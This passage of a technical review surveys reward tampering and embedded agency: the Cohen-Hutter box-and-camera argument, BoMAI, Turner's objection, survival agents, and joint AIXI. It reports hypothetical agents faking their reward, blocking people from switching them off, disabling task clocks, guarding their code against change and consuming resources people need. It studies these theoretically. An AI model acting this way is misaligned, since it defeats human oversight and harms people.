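Finally, the path test assumes that the agent plans as its diagram describes and chooses optimally. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives an example of agents that did not choose optimally. It trained them with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on two tasks in which they could reset a signal representing their own needs. The total reward available from this signal had a provable upper limit, and solving the task was optimal in every setting checked. The agents still ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task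 unsolved. They did worse than agents without the signal, but a modest penalty for each reset was enough to get them back to doing the task.

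## Rival hypotheses about what the reward measures

A causal diagram shows which parts of the world affect an agent's reward. But an agent in an unfamiliar world has to learn the diagram from experience, and its experience may fit several diagrams equally well. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent will run tests to find out which one is right. They think the answer will lead the agent to take control of its reward and defend it against people.

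### The box and the camera

Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in an article in The Decoder. Suppose a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera records. The example leaves out the usual difficulty of deciding what to reward, because the box is never wrong.

The agent can explain its past rewards with a distal model, in which the reward is the number on the box, or with a proximal model, in which the reward is something nearer the agent, the number in the camera's image. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both models fit every past reward, and more experience of the same kind can't show which is right. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen adds that there is a whole series of such models, including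 one in which the reward is the number that travels down a wire after a program has read the camera's image.

The agent can tell the two models apart by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It will then receive the number on the paper as its reward, which refutes the distal model.

The proximal model is the true one here. A reward maximiser that kept working to improve the number on the box would do so because it was wrong about its reward, so its designers would be relying on it never to discover the mistake.

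### The six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen gives six assumptions behind the argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, it is probably possible for an agent to take over the world.
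6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at a game, if winning is possible.

Assumptions 1 to 4 imply that the agent will run the test. Assumptions 5 and 6 make the result dangerous to people.

### What the test is worth

Suppose the agent considers only the distal and proximal models, and the proximal model's program is 10 bits longer. AIXI's prior then gives the distal model 1,024 times as much weight, so the proximal model has a probability of about 0.1 per cent. That probability is the same after a million ordinary steps, because both models predict the same rewards for those steps.

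Suppose also that honest work earns 0.6 per step, and that testing the models, including one repeat, costs 5 units of reward. If the proximal model is true, the agent can then leave a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the camera and gain an extra 0.4 per step. Let p be the probability of the proximal model and N the number of steps that remain. The test is worthwhile if

p × 0.4 × N > 5

If p is 1/1,025, the test is worthwhile once the number of steps left, N, exceeds about 12,800. An agent with a million steps left expects to gain about 390 from the test and lose 5 by running it. If p were one in a billion, the test would be worthwhile only with more than about 12.5 billion steps left. With five steps left, it wouldn't be worthwhile at any value of p.

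Now the agent holds up a 1 while the box shows 0.6, and receives a reward of 1. If neither model allows for errors, this eliminates the distal model. Suppose instead that the distal model allows for an occasional misreading and gives this reward a probability of 0.001, while the proximal model gives it 0.999. The odds in favour of the proximal model become

1/1,024 × 999 ≈ 0.98

This is a probability of about 49 per cent. A second test with the same result raises it to 99.9 per cent.

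An accident could provide the same evidence without any action by the agent. If glare makes the camera misread the display, and the agent knows from another source what the box was showing, it learns which number determines its reward.

### Why the agent would guard the camera

Once the agent accepts the proximal model, its best plan is the one most likely to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. If it only taped a sheet of paper over the lens, people would notice and switch it off, so it first has to make sure they can't. Even then, an asteroid or a cosmic ray might damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce such risks.

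Suppose a million steps remain, each with a reward of 1, and the agent can use energy to cut the risk of losing all that reward from one in a million to one in ten million. This raises its expected reward by only 0.9, but a reward maximiser has no reason to save energy that it doesn't need for future rewards. It would therefore use the energy even if people needed it to grow food. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would leave us no energy to survive on.

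The interviewers asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't just overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward, which sounds easier than taking over the world. He replied that people could still shut down the computer the next day. An agent that overwrote the cell would therefore have reason to secure the computer, just as it would otherwise have reason to secure the camera.

An agent that believed the distal model might also seek power, to keep the number on the box high. Cohen accepts this, but the box makes such power-seeking harmless by definition, since a high number means that the world is good. If the reward instead came from a person who typed in how satisfied they were, a distal model would refer to that person's satisfaction. An agent with this model would have a reason not to take over the world if the person would hate it.

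### Where the assumptions could fail

To support the assumption about forming hypotheses, Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts at each game to work out what earns reward. He grants that a program can do some narrow tasks well without such reasoning. AIXI satisfies the assumptions about forming hypotheses and rational planning by definition.

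Cohen has designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. He also describes a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts. In the example, both models predict 0.6 per step for honest work. For the test, the distal model predicts the worst result, in which the agent loses 5 and gains nothing. The pessimistic agent therefore never runs the test, however long its horizon.

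Whether the assumption about bias holds depends most on the agent's task. Cohen thinks it would fail for a program that only plays chess. The model "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than one with a planet, a computer on that planet, and a physical process that scores the game. If the larger model took 1,000 extra bits, no realistic horizon would justify testing it. But an agent that works in the physical world already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers. Referring to the camera's number instead of the box's then adds very little complexity, and if the agent also sees the camera's image, a prior with separate reward programs would even favour the proximal model.

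Designers might try to bias the agent towards the distal model. One of the interviewers suggested holding up false numbers during training and telling the agent that they don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would have to tell it through some physical signal, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is only slightly longer than the original and fits all the training data. Repeating the trick wouldn't help, because a single exception for the button covers any number of demonstrations. Cohen would like to see research on whether such tricks could make the proximal model much more complex.

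Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward. But if people switch off any agent they catch covering the camera, the agent may lose all its future reward by running the test. If q is the probability of getting caught, the agent would lose 0.6 per step with probability q and gain 0.4 per step with probability p. Over a long horizon, it will run the test only if q is below about two-thirds of p, or 0.065 per cent in the example. Close supervision could therefore deter this agent as long as it couldn't find a test that was harder to detect.

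A short horizon also makes testing less attractive, because the test takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Cohen warns that the agent might disable the clock that ends its task. A safe horizon therefore has to be shorter than the time the agent would need to disable the clock, which could be much less than the time it would need to take over the world.

One interviewer objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen's argument concerns agents much more capable than people, and he doesn't expect other AI systems to stop them. If those systems would also seize their rewards given the chance, the most advanced agent could promise them all maximal reward for ever, and they would have no reason to refuse. This reply assumes that the other systems are the same kind of reward maximiser and that they believe the promise.

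Cohen says the argument moves uncertainty about the future into the assumptions. He also thinks an agent too weak to take over would behave well, because people would shut it down if it didn't. If he is right, good behaviour from weaker agents is little evidence against the argument.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes the premise that trained systems aim at reward. It analyses algorithms that adjust a neural network after it acts, making the computations that led to reward more likely to recur. The reward changes the network, but the network needn't represent reward or aim at it.

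Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns that the button exists and considers pressing it. Turner expects it to decline, because its training has never rewarded a decision to act for the sake of the button. The robot may also foresee that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing the button instead of picking up rubbish.

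One might answer that training selects whatever system collects the most reward. Turner replies that such training also selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as clean floors. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their goal.

This objection doesn't apply to AIXI, which maximises reward by definition. Turner agrees, but doubts that real training leads towards anything like AIXI. He suspects the important factor is how much of a system's computation at run time is search.

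Cohen answered the objection in the interview by arguing that an agent that faces one new game after another has to treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that it can interfere with that observation. He also doubts that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. He considers evolution a slow optimiser that can learn only from real lives, so it could not prepare people for sperm banks before they existed. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test a system on imagined situations.

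The first of these replies doesn't settle the matter, because an agent can treat a score as evidence of its goal without making the score its goal. Everitt and Hutter intended their value learner to do this, but without their constraint it still maximised the observed reward.

Cohen and Turner disagree partly about words. Cohen treats "the agent believes that reward comes from winning at chess" and "the agent just wants to win at chess" as two descriptions of the same agent. In his terms, Turner's robot has an enormous bias towards a distal model about rubbish. They also disagree about whether training would give a very capable system such a bias. In 2025, Turner added that he had overlooked language models, which may already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and that training could strengthen those thoughts.

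*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a language model that researchers trained to do whatever it believed automated raters would score highly. The model extended this aim to behaviours that its training had never reinforced. Because the researchers created the aim deliberately, the result doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce it.

### An agent that cares about one episode

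Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter encountered a similar ambiguity in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, two years before the box-and-camera paper. They define an idealised agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which in the limit should have no incentive to gain power over the outside world.

BoMAI acts in episodes of m steps. At each step it displays text on a screen, and a human operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. The operator and the computer share a sealed room. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps receive a reward of 0.

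By the time BoMAI's actions can affect the outside world, the operator has given all the rewards for that episode. In a causal diagram, no path runs from an action through the outside world to a reward that BoMAI is maximising. This should remove the motive to take over the world, provided that BoMAI's model matches the diagram.

BoMAI's model might differ from the diagram of its setup. It could treat the reward as the number the operator gives or as the number stored in the computer. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI might trick the operator, who would then leave the room and start a process that alters the computer's memory to raise the reward. Both hypotheses fit the agent's history if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter conclude that a reassuring diagram doesn't guarantee that the agent will behave safely.

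### A prior that penalises memory

At the start of each episode, BoMAI selects the single most probable model of the world and plans with it. Each model is a Turing machine with a limit ℓ on the number of memory cells it can use to predict the events of an episode. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory. The prior weight of a model is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. (The weight also depends on the Turing machine, in a way that the proof leaves open.)

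This favours models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. Since the room is sealed, an accurate model can predict the whole episode from the state of the room and work out later what happened outside. A model in which the episode's rewards depend on later events outside can't postpone this work, because it needs those events to compute the rewards.

Suppose a model of the room needs 1,000 cells, and including the relevant outside events takes another 20. If β is 0.5, the penalty makes the larger model about a million times less probable than the smaller one. If β is 0.1, the larger model is 10^20 times less probable.

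### What the theorem proves

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call a model *benign* if it predicts rewards that don't depend on the outside effects of actions in the same episode. An agent that plans with a benign model expects no extra reward in that episode from gaining outside power. The paper's unambitiousness theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI will select only benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1.

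The proof first shows that a small β eventually excludes models that need more memory than a perfectly accurate one. It combines all these larger models into a single rival. For any number c, there is at most a 1/c chance that the rival infinitely often assigns the history at least c times the probability that the true model does. If β is small enough, the true model starts with more than c times the rival's prior weight. With c set to one million, the chance that BoMAI keeps selecting larger models forever is therefore at most one in a million.

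The models BoMAI selects also become arbitrarily accurate about the results of its own behaviour. The last step is to assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the perfectly accurate one. BoMAI eventually selects only accurate models that need no more memory than the perfectly accurate one, so under this assumption those models must be benign.

A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, with a probability that depends on how much BoMAI expects to learn, and this probability goes to zero. The theorem assumes that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, which makes the agent impractical to run.

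The assumption about memory is plausible, since modelling the room and part of the outside world should take more memory than modelling the room alone. But the assumption compares approximate models with a perfect one. Suppose a slightly inaccurate model of the room needs only 970 cells instead of 1,000. Adding 20 cells for outside events would bring it to 990, and the penalty would favour it over the perfect model. Under the assumption, this can't happen once the required accuracy is high enough, but nobody has proved that. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter found that, among programs with above-median scores on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. They present this as a sign that the assumption is testable.

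### Why the result holds only in the limit

The theorem puts no bound on how many episodes BoMAI needs before it selects only benign models. Until BoMAI's predictions are accurate, the assumption about memory doesn't apply, so an inaccurate model that isn't benign may be small enough to avoid the penalty.

The designer also doesn't know how small β has to be. An extremely small β has a drawback, because the penalty that excludes large models also favours mistaken models that are smaller than the true one. If the true model needs 1,000 cells and a mistaken one needs 900, the penalty favours the mistaken one by a factor of about 10^30 when β is 0.5 and 10^100 when β is 0.1. BoMAI needs enough evidence to overcome this factor, so a smaller β may delay the accuracy that the theorem depends on.

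Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter offer an argument about the early episodes that they describe as hand-waving. The agent should learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. Because the agent never observes the outside world directly, it should learn this long before it could make elaborate plans involving that world.

Even in the limit, BoMAI acts to get the operator to type a high number. A convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a correct one if the operator can't tell them apart. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter suggest that when people later discover a mistake, a better-informed team of operators could return and ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal. They think people can safely correct such mistakes by trial and error, because an agent with no outside goals can deceive the operator without trying to take over the world.

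## An agent whose code is part of the environment

BoMAI's hypotheses can include somebody altering the memory that stores its reward, but not the same person altering the program that chooses its actions. This is because BoMAI, like AIXI, treats its actions as inputs to the world, and none of its hypotheses describes where those inputs come from.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents that exist outside their environment dualistic, and says they have to be larger than the environment to model it. An embedded agent is made of the same stuff as the rest of the environment, so the environment can read, change or stop it. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

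AIXI's action rule treats each later decision as optimal, because it takes a max over the possible actions at every future step. An environment program can output any percepts, but it can't replace a max with a worse choice. These programs also take AIXI's past actions as inputs. If an electrode in the robot's processor once forced it to turn left, the history records only the action *left*. AIXI learns what happened after the turn, but no hypothesis gains weight by explaining what caused the turn.

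### The anvil and the hot computer

The wiki entry *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky, who concluded from this that AIXI and its time-limited version, AIXItl, will sooner or later let an anvil fall on themselves "just to see what happens". They can't represent an outside event that changes their own computation, so they don't treat the anvil as a threat to it.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, states the difficulty more generally as two problems: how an agent can learn about a universe that computes it (induction), and how it can achieve goals there (interaction). For an agent outside its environment, Solomonoff's theory answers three questions about induction: which environments are possible, how to score predictions, and how much weight each environment gets. Soares argues that all three are open for an agent inside its environment. Most programs don't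 contain the agent, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to contain an agent. It is also unclear whether an agent should score better for building new sensors, or for changing the world to make it easier to predict.

Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't help much. Suppose a predictor considers only programs that run for at most a million steps between observations. To run them all, it needs more than a million steps itself, and so does any world that contains it. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it exists.

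Soares illustrates the interaction problem with a game in which a box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one prize or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires a very long calculation. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot.

Suppose two agents crack the box. One calculates quickly and overheats, while the other calculates slowly and stays cool. They output the same action, but the first gets 0 prizes and the second gets 10. In AIXI's formalism, the environment receives only the action, so it can't distinguish the two agents. It could assign some probability to each result, but it couldn't represent that how the agent calculates determines which one occurs.

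### Can AIXI learn to leave the anvil alone?

A defender of AIXI can reply that it only needs to predict that certain actions will end its reward, and doesn't need to understand death. One valid environment program outputs a reward of 0 forever after the anvil falls, and AIXI gives that program some weight.

Suppose AIXI earns an average reward of r per step and has many steps left. Most of its hypotheses predict that the anvil will change nothing. Others, with total weight p₀, predict a reward of 0 forever, and some with total weight p₁ predict a reward of 1 forever. If lifting the anvil costs nothing, AIXI will drop it when

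p₁ × (1 − r) > p₀ × r

At r = 0.6, this requires p₁ to be more than 1.5 times p₀. If AIXI has no relevant evidence, the two predictions take about the same amount of extra code, so their weights should be similar. AIXI would then leave the anvil alone at r = 0.6 but drop it at r = 0.4. Yudkowsky's "will" is too strong, because AIXI doesn't experiment for its own sake. But its survival depends on the ratio of the small weights it gives to two predictions about something it has never experienced.

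Training could improve that ratio. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender of AIXI, the defender suggests lowering the reward whenever the robot lifts the anvil. The programmers could also make small, reversible changes to the hardware, such as attaching a magnet that slows one arm, until the robot has a good model of its body.

The critic has three objections. AIXI would learn which dangers the programmers notice, and might ignore one they overlooked. Brief punishments don't teach AIXI to expect zero reward forever, so it might still jump off a cliff to check for a large reward at the bottom. And it would see that punishments come from people with their hands near a button, which gives it a reason to test the cliff when nobody is around.

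The defender's reply works best for damage to the body. If crushing one motor has always made one arm useless, a short program can predict that crushing all the motors will make every action useless. Damage to the processor is harder to account for this way. A program could simulate the processor in detail, but AIXI's actions would still enter that simulation from outside. If the magnet made AIXI plan badly, the bad actions would appear in its history as ordinary choices. For the same reason, AIXI can't predict that a faster processor would improve its decisions. It could learn that people reward it for installing one, but this would only teach it to please those people.

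### When the environment can rewrite the code

In the second half of their 2011 paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the inner environment. At each step, the agent outputs a program for the delusion box, an ordinary action, and a proposal for its own next code. The environment returns a percept, which passes through the box, and the code that will run next. That code may be the agent's proposal or something else. An external, infinitely fast machine still runs the code, so computation takes no time and produces no heat.

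The agent starts with code c₀, which values an action a after history h as

v(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w · u(h′) + v(h′, c(h′))]

Here h′ is the history after the action and the new percept o, w is the weight of that step, and c is the code that the environment returns as part of o. AIXI would use the value of the best next action in place of v(h′, c(h′)), which is the value of the action that code c would choose. Suppose one button will give a reward of 1 at the next step and another will give 0, and there is a 50 per cent chance that lightning will install code that always presses the wrong one. The next step is worth 1 under AIXI's rule and 0.5 under the new rule.

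The agent still judges the future by its original utility function u, whatever code is running by then. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, 2016) concludes that being able to self-modify is harmless only for agents that anticipate the consequences and judge them by their current utility function. But this result covers only changes to the agent, so an agent that plans this way may still use the delusion box.

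### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau compare their reward maximiser with a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step when its code is still c₀ and 0 otherwise. It considers the same number of future steps as the reward maximiser. They argue that the two agents behave identically under certain conditions:

- Only two agent programs are possible. One is the original, and the other is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, makes the box output zeros, and proposes itself as the next code.
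- The agent can falsify its reward and still see everything that the inner environment outputs, including the true reward.
- Both agents already know the true environment and act optimally in it.

As long as the original code runs, the reward maximiser sets the box to output a reward of 1. Once the simpleton runs, the reward is 0. The agent therefore receives a 1 exactly when its original code is running, and its total reward equals the number of steps its code survives. Since the survival agent maximises the same number, the same policies are optimal for both. (The paper dates the survival agent's utility one step differently in its definition and in this argument, so the match is exact only after a shift of one step.)

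Suppose each step of mopping has a 0.1 per cent chance of splashing the robot's computer and turning the robot into the simpleton for good. A robot that mops for 1,000 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of keeping its code. A robot that stands in a dry corner is safe, and the box gives it the maximum reward there, so both agents go to the corner. If the householder erases idle robots, both agents will mop, unless they can find a safer way to deal with the householder.

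In this model, the agent hacks its reward, and the prospect of death makes it protect itself while it does so. Hutter had expected the prospect of an early death to discourage AIXI from hacking its reward.

The agents' behaviour depends on the conditions. If a third program could exist that only set the box to 1, the reward maximiser would let that program replace it, provided the replacement was likely to last as long. The survival agent would resist, because its code would no longer be c₀. If falsifying the reward also hid the rest of the percept, the reward maximiser might have to choose between a reward now and information that could help it survive. The survival agent would not face that choice, because it gains nothing from a false reward.

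Ring and Orseau's other agents fit the pattern less well. The goal-seeker has to replace its observations to fake success, so it might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has a similar conflict, because the information it needs to stay alive also causes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker has to survive to keep learning, but it doesn't reduce to a survival agent, because survival alone brings it no knowledge.

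### Why a survival agent may stop exploring

Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning reward maximiser will behave like the optimal one and, in the limit, identically to it. But their result about the survival agent gives some reason to doubt this.

In one environment, action 1 is safe, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. The survival agent loses one unit of utility with each deletion. Once it considers this environment probable enough, it never tries action 0 again. Action 0 may have become safe after the agent's last attempt, but the agent will never find out.

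Suppose the agent gives this environment a probability of P, and otherwise expects action 0 to open a shelter that will add 50 steps to its life. Trying the action is worthwhile only if

(1 − P) × 50 > P

so the agent stops trying once P exceeds about 98 per cent. If the shelter has since opened, an optimal survival agent would know this and go inside, but the learner stays out. Mortality makes this familiar weakness of AIXI worse, because some experiments are fatal and the agent can't repeat them.

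### Memory inside the environment

The environment in the 2011 model can rewrite the agent's code but not its history. Orseau and Ring study the opposite case in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. An agent can sometimes detect a forged history, because it may contain actions that the agent would never have chosen. But once a reward maximiser settles into predictable behaviour, an environment can forge histories that contain exactly the actions the agent would have chosen.

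They also show that a deterministic agent can do much worse than one that acts at random. In their example, the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after every step, unless the agent chooses a different action from the one it chose at step 2. Only a different action earns a reward of 1. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it earns 0 forever. With two possible actions, an agent that chooses by coin toss averages 0.5. AIXI doesn't need randomness, because its perfect record of the past lets it vary its actions.

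### The agent as bits on a tape

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) first puts the agent's code and memory in the environment, then removes the external machine that ran the code. An agent whose code and memory are in the environment is called *space-embedded*. The agent is *space-time-embedded* if the environment also computes it.

An environment that can read an agent's code can treat that agent differently from all others. Orseau and Ring note that for every space-embedded agent, some environment gives it a reward of 0 forever and gives every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

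Orseau and Ring picture the environment of a space-time-embedded agent as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which initially holds the agent's program. The environment reads and writes this tape like any other, whereas AIXI's work tape is private.

Let π₁ be the bits that the designers write on the agent's tape at the start, and πₜ the bits there at step t. The best initial program is

π* = arg max V(π₁), over all π₁ of at most l bits

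V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here ρ gives the probability of each possible next state of the tape, u assigns each sequence of states a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The limit l is the number of bits the designers are prepared to write. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only at the start, so the agent may grow later if the environment allows it.

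The formula has no separate actions, percepts or rewards, and only one maximum, over initial programs. The environment then computes everything that happens, including whatever an observer might call the agent's choices.

As an example, Orseau and Ring use the Game of Life, in which simple rules determine each grid of live and dead cells from the previous one. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and u is 1 while the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy it, so the agent may need to detect and avoid them.

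Suppose the designers consider three initial patterns. The heart of the first survives each step with probability 0.9, and that of the second with probability 0.5. The third has a 0.8 chance of surviving the first step, while it builds a wall that keeps it safe from then on. If only the next two steps count, equally, the values are:

| Initial pattern | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0.9 + 0.81)/2 | 0.855 |
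| Second | (0.5 + 0.25)/2 | 0.375 |
| Third | (0.8 + 0.8)/2 | 0.8 |

The first pattern is best. But if the next ten steps count equally, its value falls to about 0.59 while the third pattern's stays at 0.8, so the designers should choose the third. They don't need to know whether that pattern plans or knows that it is building a wall.

The same method can score programs in the game with the hot computer. Each candidate program runs on hardware that heats up as it computes, and V gives the program's expected number of prizes. V therefore includes the benefit of cracking the box slowly, which keeps the hardware cool.

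### Whose utility function is it?

The utility function u and the weights γₜ belong to the definition of V, and π* need not contain either of them. Orseau and Ring write that only those who write the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. The utility function therefore expresses what these people want from the program. (The programmers are themselves part of the environment, so one could ask what produced them too.)

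This changes the question of who controls the reward, because the formula has no boundary between agent and environment for a reward to cross. It evaluates the states directly. If u is 1 when the floor is clean, a program scores nothing by writing "clean" in its own memory and leaving the floor dirty. The best program might pursue clean floors, or it might pursue something else that happens to produce them. It could be a reward maximiser with an internal reward signal, if the designers expected such a program to clean well.

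The designers can still make the old mistake themselves by choosing a u that returns the number in a certain memory cell. The best initial program then writes the maximum there and protects the cell. To avoid this, u has to depend on the floor itself, which is possible because Orseau and Ring allow πₜ to cover the whole environment after the first step. But, as with Hibbard's model-based agents, the designers have to specify which bits represent a clean floor.

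The designers also have to supply ρ. Soares objects that ρ already describes their beliefs about the world, so the definition gives little guidance on how an embedded agent should form its own. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that ρ is poorly understood. The definition also avoids self-reference by scoring every program from outside. The best program may reason about itself if that helps, but the formula doesn't show how.

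### A definition with very few assumptions

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the most extreme version, in which the agent is only bits on the environment's tape, seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness. But they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions.

The Game of Life supports their objection. A block of four live cells never changes if nothing hits it. If the heart is such a block and no gliders ever come, the best agent is the block on its own. The definition doesn't require an agent to learn, plan or perceive, and an agent would do so only if ρ and u made it worthwhile. Proving anything general about agents is therefore hard without assuming something about both ρ and u. AIXI's dualism is unrealistic, but it gives theorists actions and percepts to reason about. Orseau and Ring concede a similar point for narrow AI, where hiding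 the interaction loop makes it harder to reason about an agent's actions.

Despite the objection, the definition is still a valid statement of the problem that designers of an embedded agent face. But it helps little in predicting what a solution would do, including whether it would seize a reward signal.

The later paper *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a similar model with more structure to study agents that approve changes to themselves only when they can find a suitable proof. An agent whose reasoning about its successors is too powerful can become inconsistent and approve obviously bad changes, while one whose reasoning is too weak can't approve even obviously good changes.

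In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) assume that the environment is *local*, meaning that nearby cells determine each cell's next state, as in the Game of Life. They define an agent as a region with inputs, outputs and an internal state. They prove that if everything that affects the internal state comes through the inputs, the region behaves like an ordinary agent interacting with a partly hidden environment. This restores the boundary between agent and environment, but only for regions that meet the condition.

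Lewandowski and colleagues say that earlier work on AIXI and its embedded version didn't consider learning with limited capacity. Orseau and Ring's agents do have only the time and memory that their environment provides, but Orseau and Ring prove nothing in the 2012 paper about how these agents would learn within those limits. Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal called *interactivity*, which an agent achieves by making its future behaviour complex but predictable from its past experience. This goal doesn't need an external reward, though the agent's inputs may include one. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and argue that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it ever stops learning.

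## Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs, so none of them can explain an action. An obvious fix is to let them predict the actions too. Wyeth (2025) writes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that he once thought this solved the problem, but later found that it causes new ones. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI* and note that earlier writers usually assumed it would fail but hadn't proved it.

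### One prior over actions and percepts

AIXI's prior gives the probability of the percepts e₁…eₜ given the actions a₁…aₜ. Joint AIXI's prior, J, gives the probability of the whole history a₁e₁…aₜeₜ. J is Solomonoff's universal prior applied to a sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so each hypothesis describes an agent and its environment together. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls such a hypothesis a *universe*.

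To choose an action, joint AIXI needs to know what is likely to follow it. It gets this from the conditional probability

J(e | h, a) = J(h, a, e) / J(h, a)

where h is the history so far, a is the action and e is the next percept. It then plans with AIXI's action rule. The reward is part of e, as in AIXI.

After an electrode has forced the robot to turn left, joint AIXI gives more weight to universes in which the current causes left turns. But it doesn't use this evidence when choosing its actions, because it plans as if it will take the best action at every future step. It can predict that the electrode will make it turn left and still plan to turn right.

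### Actions as evidence about the world

In AIXI, only percepts change the weights of the hypotheses, but in joint AIXI the agent's own actions change them too, because a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts an action better than the others.

Suppose two universes are equally likely. In the first, the builders wanted a mopping robot, so the robot mops with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 for mopping. In the second, they wanted something else, so it mops with probability 0.1 and gets 0 for mopping. Standing still earns 0.6 in both. If an agent keeps the two weights equal, it values mopping at 0.5 and stands still. Joint AIXI instead updates the weights as if it had already mopped. This raises the first universe's weight to 0.9, so Joint AIXI values mopping at 0.9 and mops.

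This is evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Mopping doesn't change what the builders wanted, so a causal reasoner would leave the weights equal.

Evidential reasoning works well if the robot's choice reflects its builders' intentions. If the prior only happens to link the two, joint AIXI mops for a bad reason, although a reward of 0 would soon correct it.

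A prior that treats policy and environment as independent removes the effect. The robot's actions then give it information only about its policy, and Wyeth and Hutter show that its predictions of percepts match those of AIXI's prior up to a constant factor.

### A reward equal to the action

The simplest test environment has no observations. At each step the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to its choice. The actions 1, 0, 0, 1 therefore produce the history 1, 1; 0, 0; 0, 0; 1, 1.

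AIXI's prior includes a short program for this rule. If the program takes 10 bits, the prior gives the correct series of rewards a probability of at least 1/1,024, however long the series is and whatever the actions are. AIXI can therefore give the correct next reward a probability of 1/2 or less at most 10 times.

Every hypothesis in the joint prior must assign probabilities to the actions as well as the rewards, so none consists only of the rule that the reward equals the action. Under one hypothesis, each action is a fair coin toss and the reward equals the action. This hypothesis predicts every reward correctly, but the probability it assigns to the history halves with each action, falling to 2^−100 after 100 steps. A hypothesis that predicts the actions better will eventually outweigh it, even if it predicts the next reward incorrectly. That reward then rules out the second hypothesis,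 but there are infinitely many others like it.

If the actions follow a computable pattern, some universe predicts both the actions and the rewards, and the joint prior's predictions come to match that universe's. An adversary therefore needs an incomputable series of actions. To show that a suitable series exists, Wyeth and Hutter rely on earlier work by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane on predicting selected bits of a sequence. Along this series, the probability of the correct reward keeps dropping below some fixed level under 1. If that level were 0.9, a hundred such drops would push the probability of the whole series of rewards below 0.00003. As the drops continue, that probability goes to zero, whereas AIXI's prior never gives the same rewards a probability below 1/1,024.

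### What normalising repairs

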